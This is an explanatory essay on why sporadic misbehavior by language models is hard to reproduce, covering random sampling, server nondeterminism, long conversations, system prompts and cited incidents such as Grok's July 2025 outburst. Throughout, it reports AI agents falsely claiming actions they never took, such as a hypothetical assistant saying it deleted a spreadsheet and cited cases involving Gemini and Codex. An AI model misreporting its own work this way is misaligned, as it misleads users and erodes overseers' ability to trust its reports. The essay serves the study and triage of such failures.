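# Reporting AI misbehavior that appears only sometimes

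## What it means to reproduce a report of model misbehavior

When a user or an outside researcher reports that a large language model broke its developer's published rules on how it should behave, the developer's staff usually try to reproduce the failure, which means making it happen again. This practice comes from ordinary software, where the same input nearly always gives the same result. A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and it picks its words partly at random, so a failure that one person saw clearly may not happen again when someone else looks for it.

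In a hypothetical case, a user has worked for three hours with an AI assistant that can read, move and delete files in a shared folder. Around the ninetieth message, she asks it to delete an old spreadsheet of customer addresses. The assistant falsely replies that it has deleted the file. The folder's history contains no deletion, and a colleague opens the spreadsheet the next morning. The user sends the developer a screenshot and a short description. An employee there starts a new session, uploads a spreadsheet, asks the assistant to delete it and checks the folder. He does this ten times. Each time, the assistant deletes the file and truthfully says that it did, so he closes the report.

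Neither of them has done anything unreasonable, and yet the ten attempts tell us very little about whether the user was right.

Misbehavior here means model conduct that goes against what the developer says the model should do, whether or not a user provoked it. Examples include a model giving forbidden instructions because a user tricked it and an assistant misstating its own work unprompted. The term leaves open whether the model in any sense "meant" to deceive. A report is a claim, submitted to a developer or reporting program, that a model misbehaved. Triage is the first review of a report, in which a triager accepts it, sends it back or closes it.

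In *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a common reporting system, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also distinguish incidents from flaws. An incident is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviors that allows such a breach. The spreadsheet that stayed in the folder is an incident, and it still happened even if every later attempt goes correctly. The assistant's tendency to claim deletions it never made would be a flaw, and repeat attempts can test only this tendency.

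Real cases resemble the invented one. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behavior in AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), describes a Gmail clean-up in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts a complaint about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which said it had started a development server, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected a network request. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the program that executes the agent's commands had no record of the calls.

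It is unclear how often ordinary users encounter this. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, sorted Reddit complaints about agents and found that the agent had misreported its own actions in 679 of 6,623 failure instances (10.3 percent). The share of complaints is a poor guide to frequency, because when the researchers asked 73 experienced users which failures they had encountered, the answers bore almost no relation to the ranking on Reddit.

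### The path of a report

Many of the procedures for handling such reports come from computer security. A bug bounty program is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find security flaws in an organization's products. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into four stages: a researcher submits a finding, reviewers validate it, the vendor fixes the confirmed flaw, and the program pays the reward. Many organizations run their programs on shared platforms, such as HackerOne for Anthropic and Bugcrowd for OpenAI.

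Validation comes before the fix and the payment, so a report that doesn't pass it leads to neither, even if the misbehavior was real. Reviewers rely on reproduction to validate reports because it is the easiest way to separate true claims from plausible ones. In *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (Ayala, Ngo and Garcia, 2024), open-source maintainers rated the difficulties of reviewing bug bounty reports, and a missing demonstration or test case came third.

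On HackerOne, a reviewer closes a report under a label such as Resolved, Informative, Duplicate, Not Applicable or Spam. None of these is specific to a failure that the reviewer tried to reproduce and could not. Zheng and colleagues categorized the reasons reviewers had rejected reports of leaked information, the most common type in their collection, and put known bugs, false positives and "unreproducible problems" in one category. They describe Not Applicable as the label for a report without a valid reproducible issue. If the employee in the invented case used these labels, a later reader of the file could not tell whether he had concluded that the user was mistaken or had only been unable to reproduce what she saw.

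The fix for a model can also be a change to its documentation. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports. The organizers paid for evidence that the model's public documentation needed changing, as McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues recount in *To Err is AI* (2024). One participant showed that the model readily gave legal advice, some of it made up. The developer responded by ruling out that use in writing, without patching the model during the event.

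### How a model writes

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It takes in the whole conversation so far and computes a probability for every token it could write next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. This continues until the reply is complete.

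Suppose the assistant hasn't deleted anything, and it samples its next words with a 95 percent chance of "I couldn't delete" and a 5 percent chance of "I've deleted". About one user in twenty will get the false opening. Because the model continues from its own words, the rest of that reply will tend to fit the opening, with a confirmation and perhaps an offer to tidy up the remaining files.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. High values give unlikely tokens more of a chance, and at zero the software should always pick the likeliest one. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a study of bugs in AI agents, gives this variability as one reason why such bugs are harder to reproduce than others. (Even at zero, identical requests can get different answers, for reasons that lie in the servers.)

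The conversation that the model works from also contains text the user did not type. The company that offers the assistant, which may not be the company that built the model, usually places instructions before the first message. These instructions, called the system prompt, cover what the assistant is for, which tools it has and what it should refuse. Users normally do not see them, and may not know which model answered either. A model version is one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine every probability above. A product name is much less specific. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, a name that covers several model families, versions and modes, which people reach through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Developers told them they need the model, the version and the access channel to repair a flaw, but most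 of the reporting systems they examined collect only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

### Exact reproduction and rate reproduction

When a model misbehaves only sometimes, "I could not reproduce it" can refer to either exact reproduction or rate reproduction. Exact reproduction means getting the same output again from the same input. Rate reproduction means finding the same behavior at about the same frequency over many attempts.

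Exact reproduction is the wrong test because a model can repeat the same lie in different words. Suppose the assistant's false reply was 50 tokens long, and the software had a 90 percent chance of drawing each one. The chance of drawing the same 50 again is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about half of one percent. A model that lied about the deletion in every session would therefore fail the test more than 99 times in 100.

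Running the test at temperature zero may make the reply repeat word for word, but it does not show how often the deployed assistant misleads people, which is what the developer needs to know. A falsehood that users meet six times in ten may then appear every time, and one that they meet once in twenty may never appear.

Rate reproduction means directly estimating the failure rate, which is the share of attempts under stated conditions in which the misbehavior occurs. The elicitation probability is narrower. It is the probability that one particular input produces the behavior in a single sampled output. In the invented case, that input is the entire three-hour session up to and including the request to delete the file, while a failure rate might cover all long sessions in which a user asks for a deletion. The employee measured neither. He tried short, fresh sessions and learned that the failure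 rate in those is probably not high.

Ten clean attempts are weak evidence that a rare misbehavior is absent. If the misbehavior occurs with probability *p* in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten are clean is (1 − *p*)^10. For a failure that occurs in half of attempts, that chance is about 0.1 percent, so ten clean results would be strong evidence against it. The chance rises to 60 percent for a failure that occurs once in twenty attempts, and to 90 percent for one that occurs once in a hundred. At that last rate, an assistant that handles a million such requests would still mislead about ten thousand users.

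Some misbehavior is common enough that someone who repeats the original test should see it within a few runs. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which agents had to review a set of files. The agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9 percent of runs, and between 59 and 96 percent of these incomplete runs, depending on the model, ended in a misleading account of the work. Failures are harder to reproduce when they occur in only a few percent of runs, or when they need conditions the triager has not recreated.

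A failure rate can also show whether a bad output is one of the occasional errors every language model makes or a sign of a deeper problem. Reproducing the output once does not show this. McGregor and colleagues raise the question about two incidents in which lawyers filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had invented, asking whether these reflected only the system's "known failure rate" or something deeper. Their panel most often rejected reports for showing only one instance of a known failure, and it pressed participants to show that the model failed systematically. This demand was fair because the event's software logged every prompt and output, so nobody could run a prompt fifty times and submit only the one bad reply.

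I don't think reviewers' workload is a defense of exact reproduction, although it is the obvious objection to requiring many runs. Someone has to read each of the fifty or five hundred runs per report, which is a lot to ask of a reviewer with a long queue. A rule that demands one working demonstration is at least easy to apply.

 

Cost is a reason to ration attempts. It does not turn ten clean results into a refutation.

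### "Works for me"

The demand for a demonstration that works every time made sense in software debugging, where it arose. For *What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (2008), Bettenburg, Just and colleagues surveyed people who fixed or reported bugs in three large open-source projects, Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla. They received 466 responses, 156 from developers and 310 from reporters, and discarded about a quarter as inconsistent. Of the developers who had used steps to reproduce (the list of actions that leads to the failure), 83 percent put them among the three items that had helped most. Stack traces, which record what a program was executing when it crashed, came next at 57 percent. Developers rated errors in the steps as the most severe problem, just ahead of missing information.

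Reporters knew this. Their view of what developers need closely matched the developers' own (rank correlation 0.84), but it did not match what they supplied (−0.04). Bettenburg and colleagues point to difficulty as the cause and rule out ignorance. Of the reporters who had supplied steps to reproduce, 51 percent counted them among the three hardest items to provide, even though each had filed at least 25 reports.

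Misbehavior is harder to reproduce in a language model. The steps that led to the undeleted spreadsheet span ninety messages and include a system prompt and a model version that the user cannot see. There is no stack trace, because nothing crashed. Chen and colleagues examined 255 bugs that arose only when a model gave a particular kind of reply, and in 108 of them the agent appeared to run normally but produced a wrong result.

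Bug trackers have long let developers label a report "works for me" or "non-reproducible" when nobody can repeat the bug. Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah (2014), in *Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports*, counted how often developers used this label in five open-source projects and one company's private tracker. Of 188,319 reports, 32,124 (17 percent) had carried it at least once. The share ranged from 4 percent at the company to 28 percent for the Firefox browser. Firefox's tracker closed some reports automatically. If no second user had confirmed a bug after three months, the tracker posted a warning, then marked the bug non-reproducible two weeks later unless something had changed.

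The researchers then read 1,643 of these reports to find out why repetition had failed:

| Cause | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Another repair had already removed the bug | 45% |
| The reporter's and developer's computers or settings differed | 24% |
| The report lacked information | 14% |
| The reporter and developer expected different behavior | 12% |
| The failure occurred at random | 3% |
| Other | 2% |

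The label came into use when chance explained about one case in thirty. A developer who tried the steps and didn't see the problem could reasonably suspect an old version or an odd setting, and would often be right. With a language model, chance affects every reply. The older causes still apply too. The employee's fresh session differs from the user's long one much as two computers differ, and the developer may have changed the model between the user's session and the employee's first attempt.

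The small share of these reports later marked as fixed doesn't prove that closing them was right. Developers eventually marked only 3 percent as fixed, and in a sample of those, about two thirds had received an actual change to the code, which makes roughly 2 percent of the whole. But nearly half of the reports in the table described real bugs that someone had repaired under another heading. The share later marked as fixed was also 17 percent at the company, compared with 1 percent for Firefox. Joorabchi and colleagues suggest that commercial developers try harder with difficult reports because they have more at stake. They offer this only as a possibility, and one company is limited evidence. If they are right, the number of unrepeatable reports that turn out to be true depends partly on how hard anyone looks.

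They also give an example of what can happen when a report is wrongly closed. A man found that he could post on any Facebook user's wall and reported it. Facebook's engineers replied that the report "did not have enough technical information for us to take action on it", and he then exposed the vulnerability publicly.

Under the definition that Joorabchi and colleagues adapted from the bug tracker Bugzilla, a bug is non-reproducible when all attempts to repeat it have failed and reading the system's code gives no clue why it would occur. The second condition has no counterpart for models. A developer who could not trigger a failure could still find the faulty line by reading the source. The employee with the spreadsheet has billions of weights instead of readable code, so he has to decide from his ten attempts alone.

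## Why identical requests get different answers

Two people can send a model the same text and get different replies because the software draws each token partly at random. The server's arithmetic also varies slightly from one request to the next, which changes the probabilities used in the draw. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the variation in arithmetic is harder to remove because it depends on how many other people are using the service.

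### How one unlikely token leads to a bad reply

A model gives every token it could write next a score, called a logit. The software converts the logits into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*y*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*y*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*, *y*ᵢ is its logit, *T* is the temperature, and the sum runs over every token in the model's vocabulary. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits, so the most likely token gains probability, while a temperature above 1 narrows the gaps.

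Suppose the assistant from the spreadsheet case has deleted nothing and is about to begin its reply. Only three tokens have a real chance of coming first: "Unfortunately", with a logit of 6, "Sorry", with 4.5, and "Done", with 3. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Temperature | "Unfortunately" | "Sorry" | "Done" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 78.6% | 17.5% | 3.9% |
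| 1.5 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

At temperature 1, about one reply in 26 opens with "Done". If 95 percent of those replies go on to claim that the file is gone, the user gets a false reply 3.7 percent of the time. After the unlikely first word, each token was likely given the ones before it, so the false reply reads as smoothly as a true one.

A triager who tests at temperature 0.5 would see "Done" only about once in 425 replies, and other settings can remove it altogether. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company's software draws only from the most likely tokens, including just enough of them for their combined probability to reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. At temperature 0.5, "Unfortunately" and "Sorry" together pass 0.99, so the false "Done" could never occur with that threshold, though it could with 0.999.

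Anyone who can see token probabilities can find signs of a rare reply without waiting for the model to produce it. OpenAI's programming interface (API) can return the log probability of each token in a reply, along with up to 20 alternatives. In a sample response in the API reference, a model answers a greeting with "Hello", which had a 73 percent chance, while "Hi" had a 27 percent chance. Similarly, the probabilities for a reply that truthfully began with "Unfortunately" could show that "Done" had a 4 percent chance. That figure would cover only the choice of the first word, though. A model that reasons at length before it answers has already sampled hundreds of tokens by then, and the probabilities for the first word depend on all of them.

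### Why temperature zero still varies

At *T* = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and takes the token with the highest logit, a method called greedy decoding. Even so, identical requests often get different replies in practice.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, using five models that newer ones have since replaced, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3. They ran eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times each on every model at temperature zero. On some sets, a model's accuracy differed by as much as 15 percent between its best and worst runs. When GPT-4o answered college mathematics questions with a few solved examples in the prompt, the ten runs did not produce identical text for any question, and they all picked the same answer for only half of the questions. Answers also varied more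 when they were longer.

When Atil and colleagues ran the smaller Llama model on their own hardware, without the optimizations that make commercial services fast, its answers stopped varying. They suspected that the optimizations caused the variation but could not check, because other companies ran the commercial services.

Answers to identical requests still vary at temperature zero. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 ordinary prompts ten times each at that setting and measured exact-match rates of 58.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 98.5 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

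Identical requests can get different answers partly because computers round numbers. They store most numbers in floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,230 + 4 + 4. If it adds from the left, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, then does the same after adding the second 4, so the total is 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, includes a test that added the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders and produced 102 different totals.

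The programs that carry out a language model's calculations, called kernels, normally fix the order of addition in advance. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, one chip repeated a large matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got the same result to the last bit every time. Many engineers had assumed that the chips changed the order. A graphics processor has many cores working in parallel, and if each core added its result to a total as soon as it finished, the order would depend on which finished first. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this does not happen when a language model runs.

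The order in which a server adds numbers depends on how many requests it is processing together. Servers group requests from many users into a batch because this is more efficient. When the batch is large, there is enough work for each core to compute whole sums by itself. When the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum into pieces, sends them to different cores and adds up the partial totals. The two methods round at different points. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so their traffic can affect a user's reply even though none of their text gets into it.

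In long conversations, a server usually stores its intermediate results from earlier messages and computes only what is new. Unless the engineers have prevented this, the order in which it adds numbers also depends on how much of the text it already has stored results for. A triager who loads all ninety saved messages at once may therefore get slightly different logits from the ones behind the user's reply, even if every word is the same.

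These rounding differences are tiny, and greedy decoding hides most of them. If the logits for "Unfortunately" and "Sorry" are 1.5 apart, rounding won't change which one is chosen. When the two highest logits are almost equal, however, rounding can change the chosen token, and that one token can change the rest of the text.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918. At token 103, where his birthplace began, 992 responses continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The responses diverged further after that.

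The researchers then replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 texts came out identical. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because they changed only the suspected cause and the variation disappeared. It is weaker evidence about misbehavior, because both birthplaces are correct and a single harmless prompt cannot show how often rounding changes a model's statement from true to false.

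Batch-invariant kernels are slower. On Qwen3-8B, running on one graphics processor, standard software produced 1,000 short replies in 26 seconds. The batch-invariant version, which the researchers had made little effort to optimize, took 55 seconds, or 42 after they improved one of the kernels.

The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models, soon built a deterministic mode on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34.35 percent, compared with 61.5 percent for the Thinking Machines version. The two teams timed different workloads, so the figures are only roughly comparable. In tests of 50 trials each on Qwen3-8B, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one. At its release, the mode did not work with mixture-of-experts models such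 as Qwen3-235B, which use only part of their network for each token. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, which is sensible because a company that used it for all its customers would need extra computing time for every request, including the great majority that nobody disputes.

### When the servers were at fault

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that the answers had gotten worse, while others noticed nothing. Anthropic later traced the complaints to three separate faults in the systems that ran the models.

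The fault that affected the most people was in routing. From August 5, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer conversations, which made the answers worse. At first this happened to about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made the misrouting far more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. This share is much higher because each person sends many messages.

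The routing was also "sticky". Once a user's request reached the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. One person could therefore have repeated problems while a colleague with the same question had none.

Stickiness also makes repeat attempts less informative. When 0.8 percent of requests were misrouted, a triager who sent ten unrelated requests had a 92 percent chance of missing the fault. In the worst hour, the chance was still 17 percent. But if the ten requests had belonged to one conversation, they would mostly have gone to the same server, and the chance of missing the fault in that hour would have been closer to 84 percent. The formula for ten clean attempts doesn't apply in that case because it assumes that the attempts are independent.

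A second fault began on August 25, when Anthropic misconfigured some servers that used Google's TPU chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an answer to a question in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code sometimes had obvious syntax errors. Anthropic undid the change on September 2.

The remaining fault most closely resembles a failure that can't be reproduced. Anthropic had rewritten the code that chooses tokens and released the new version on August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both dates). The change exposed an error in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. At certain batch sizes, and only with some model configurations, the shortcut returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. The error also depended on which operations ran before or after and whether engineers had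 turned on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

In the spreadsheet example, dropping the most likely token would remove "Unfortunately", and the model would choose between the other two. The chance of "Done" at temperature 1 would rise from 3.9 to 18 percent, with no change to the model's weights. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic describes lower quality and garbled text and does not report that any of the faults made Claude deceive anyone.

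Several things kept Anthropic from confirming users' reports. The first complaints looked like the usual mix of feedback, and the company did not open an investigation until late August. Its standard tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. The three faults also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports seemed contradictory. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

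The engineers never reproduced the token-selection fault on Sonnet 4, despite what the postmortem calls extensive investigation. They removed the new code from Sonnet 4 anyway, as a precaution, because they had confirmed the fault on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, and knew a mechanism that could affect both. They also removed it from Claude Opus 3 because users' complaints about that model matched the fault. In both cases, this evidence took the place of reproducing the fault.

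Even the date a fault ended was uncertain. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public log of the incident, lists the routing fault as resolved in its September 9 entry and gives September 4 as its last day. According to the postmortem, Anthropic began deploying the fix on September 4 and finished rolling it out on its own platform only by September 16. Someone who reported bad output on September 10 might have been right, but a triager who relied on the log would have had good reason to close the report.

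All of these figures come from Anthropic, and no one outside the company has published a check of them, though it had little to gain from exaggerating its failure. Anthropic says detailed user reports helped its engineers isolate the faults.

### Seeds and configuration fingerprints

Repeating a reply at an ordinary temperature requires the same random draws as well as a stable server. Software calculates random numbers from a starting value, called a seed, and the same seed gives the same numbers. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a seed with each request, so the same input and seed give the same reply at any temperature.

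OpenAI has offered outsiders a weaker version of this. Its *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) introduced a seed setting and a system fingerprint, a code in each response that identifies the configuration of OpenAI's servers. If two replies to the same request had different fingerprints, a change at OpenAI might explain why the replies differed. The company promised only that outputs would be "mostly" consistent. Customers could not have learned anything about batch sizes from either feature.

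As of October 2026, OpenAI's API reference marks both the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated, which warns developers not to build on them. But as late as June 2026, OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide still recommended using the two together. A developer who started the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reported finding no seed setting in Responses, another OpenAI interface. Some models also don't allow a temperature of zero. In another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user posted an error message that rejected a temperature of 0.1 because the model accepted only the default of 1.

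Some other services still offer a seed setting, but don't guarantee identical output. Microsoft documents reproducible output for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service. LangChain, an independent programming library, describes a seed setting for Google's models as a best effort, and warns that changing other settings can alter the response even when the seed stays the same.

Losing the fingerprint may matter more to people who report misbehavior than losing the seed. The seed only mostly worked, so nobody could use it to prove that a failure was absent. The fingerprint let an outsider show that the system the triager tested was configured differently from the one that failed, whether the company had changed its servers or the model version.

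### What an exact replay would give a triager

If a developer served every reply deterministically and recorded the seed, its staff could reproduce a disputed reply word for word by loading the user's saved conversation, including the system prompt. They would need the same weights, software and type of chip, because batch-invariant kernels do not guarantee identical results across different chips or software versions. Any tools the assistant had used would also have to return the same results as before.

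If a developer has kept the original reply, a replay is useful mainly for finding out why the model wrote it. An engineer could inspect the probabilities at each token, find the point where the model produced "Done" rather than "Unfortunately", then change one instruction in the system prompt and run the conversation again with everything else fixed. If the developer kept the settings and the seed but not the reply, a replay could also settle whether a screenshot was genuine.

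Only the organization that runs the server can do any of this, because users cannot control the kernels or the batch. The deterministic mode also has to be on when the failure happens. If the developer switches it on after receiving the report, future replies become repeatable, but the developer cannot recover the random draw that produced the misleading reply.

Exact replays cannot measure the failure rate, because a thousand replays with the same seed amount to one observation. Greedy decoding has the same limitation. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a school mathematics question that the small model Qwen2-7B answered correctly with greedy decoding. Of 128 answers sampled at temperature 1, 89 percent were wrong.

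To estimate the rate, the triager has to use a different seed for each attempt. In the spreadsheet example, 1,000 seeds at temperature 1 should produce about 39 replies that open with "Done", and on a deterministic server an engineer could replay any of them.

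## How conversation history, system prompts and model versions hide a failure

When the assistant falsely said that it had deleted the spreadsheet, it was working from ninety messages, the operator's system prompt, and anything the software had added from memory, files or the web. It was also running whichever model version the company had in service that day. The employee who tested it used a fresh session with little more than the user's last request. He could have gotten some of the missing conditions from the user and rebuilt others, but some were available only to the company that ran the assistant.

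### Long conversations

Because a model works from the whole conversation so far, a mistake in one reply becomes part of the input for every later reply. Suppose that at message 20 the assistant said it had deleted an old invoice, but the deletion had failed and the user did not notice. That false confirmation is still in the conversation at message 90, where it may make a second one more likely than in a fresh session, which contains no such example.

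A long session also gives a rare mistake more chances to appear. The assistant had written roughly 45 replies by message 90. If each reply had an independent 2 percent chance of containing a mistake like this, about 60 percent of sessions that long would contain at least one, compared with 2 percent of sessions with a single reply.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when a model receives a task in pieces. They took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into parts. The instructions asked models to write code, query databases, call software tools, solve school mathematics problems, caption tables or summarize documents. One problem asks how long Jay will need to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only when Jay will be ready for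 the snowball fight, and the numbers arrive later, at most one per message. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user and chose which part to reveal next.

The researchers tested 15 models under three conditions and ran every instruction ten times in each, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. A model received the original instruction in one message, its parts spread over several messages, or all its parts listed in one message.

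Performance was 39 percent lower on average when the parts came in separate messages. When the same parts came together in one message, models kept 95 percent of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Most of the drop came from inconsistency between runs. A model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16 percent, while the gap between its best and worst runs (the 10th percentile) more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Two people could give the same model the same information in the same order and both accurately report opposite results.

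Laban and colleagues found that the models tended to answer before they had all the information, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely too heavily on their own earlier answers. Lowering the temperature did not solve this. For GPT-4o, a temperature of zero reduced the gap between good and bad runs from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the whole instruction came in one message. When the instruction was split across several messages, the gap was still about 30 points, even with the simulated user also at temperature zero. The researchers explain that one different token in an early reply can lead to growing differences later. Rounding differences that rarely matter in a short exchange therefore have many more chances to affect a long one.

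Condensing a long conversation into one clear request saves time when testing a report, but it can hide the failure, because models in the experiment did almost as well as usual when given such a request. Restating the task at the end of a split conversation also helped, raising GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks from 59 to 77, compared with 93 for the original instruction. A triager who loads the user's full conversation and then adds a tidier version of the user's last request could therefore hide part of the problem. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new one with everything in a single message. That helps users get the work done, but a triager needs to keep the original conversation to reproduce the failure.

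The experiment is limited as evidence about misbehavior because it scored whether models completed a task, not whether they deceived anyone. It also used simulated users and models that are now old, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a smaller test with two models, the problem appeared as soon as the researchers split an instruction over two messages, so length was not the main cause. But when they had models translate a document a few sentences at a time, performance held up, probably because each part could be translated without the rest. A ninety-message session of separate small jobs might therefore be less risky than a ten-message session in which the user keeps changing one request.

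Evidence that long conversations affect conduct as well as accuracy comes mainly from companies' statements about their own products. In February 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users. GeekWire reported that the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose was so unsettled by talking to it that he could not sleep afterward. After the first week, Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing & Edge* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft suggested that very long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

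Microsoft then limited conversations to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. It said most users found their answers within five exchanges and only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. The limit protected users quickly, but it also kept anyone from reaching a fifteenth question. Someone who had gotten a hostile reply at question 20 could no longer reproduce it, and a triager using the public product would have found nothing wrong, whether or not Microsoft had changed the model. Microsoft soon raised the limits to six and 60, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, and said it wanted to bring back longer chats.

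Two and a half years later, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described a similar problem, saying that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards. A triager who tested only the first message would see the correct behavior.

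OpenAI has since reported progress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that the company's latest models were over 95 percent reliable in a new set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to cause failures. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that further changes had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others.

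It is hard to tell from these figures how often the failure still happens, because the May announcement does not give the starting rate. A 50 percent improvement could be a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90 percent. The figures come from OpenAI's internal tests and cover a narrow set of dangerous topics. They support the point that a model can behave differently late in a conversation, but a triager cannot use them to estimate how likely an assistant is to misreport a deletion.

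The user is usually the best person to preserve a conversation, because she can copy it. The triager needs both sides of it. If he types only her messages into a new session, the model will write different replies, and a later message such as "no, the other folder" may no longer make sense. If he has the full text and access to the model, he can load the conversation and sample the next reply many times. This method is called prefix replay, and the next section explains it.

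### System prompts

A change to the system prompt can alter an assistant's behavior for every user at once without changing the model's weights. The operator can undo the change within minutes, and anyone who tests the assistant afterward may find no trace of the failure.

This happened to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which replies to posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced this to a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before. The update mistakenly added old instructions to the ones telling Grok how to interpret users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled Grok.

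To find the cause, xAI used ablation, removing parts of a system one at a time to see which matter. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the three instructions xAI identified. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the post's author engaged. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that the change had made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones.

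The failure therefore depended on both the instructions and the posts Grok was answering. A triager could have missed it by asking Grok a neutral question during those 16 hours, or by using the same extremist thread after xAI removed the instructions.

The company also said that the cause was independent of the language model underneath Grok. This is a plausible explanation of what changed on July 7, but it doesn't rule out a problem in the model. On July 12, Musk posted that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025) reports. Both statements could be true, because the instructions may have triggered the outburst while the weights determined how the model responded to them. In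 that case, removing the instructions would stop the failure on X but leave the underlying tendency in place, and another prompt might trigger it again.

People outside xAI had little chance of working this out. The company had begun publishing Grok's system prompts two months earlier, after another incident. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that someone made an unauthorized change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14. Grok then made statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). IT-Online reported that xAI promised to let the public review every change to the prompt and said it would add checks to stop employees from making changes without review.

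Yet Willison pointed out that one of the instructions xAI blamed for the July incident was missing from the published history. The company had been updating that history by hand, so he recommended that it do so automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt.

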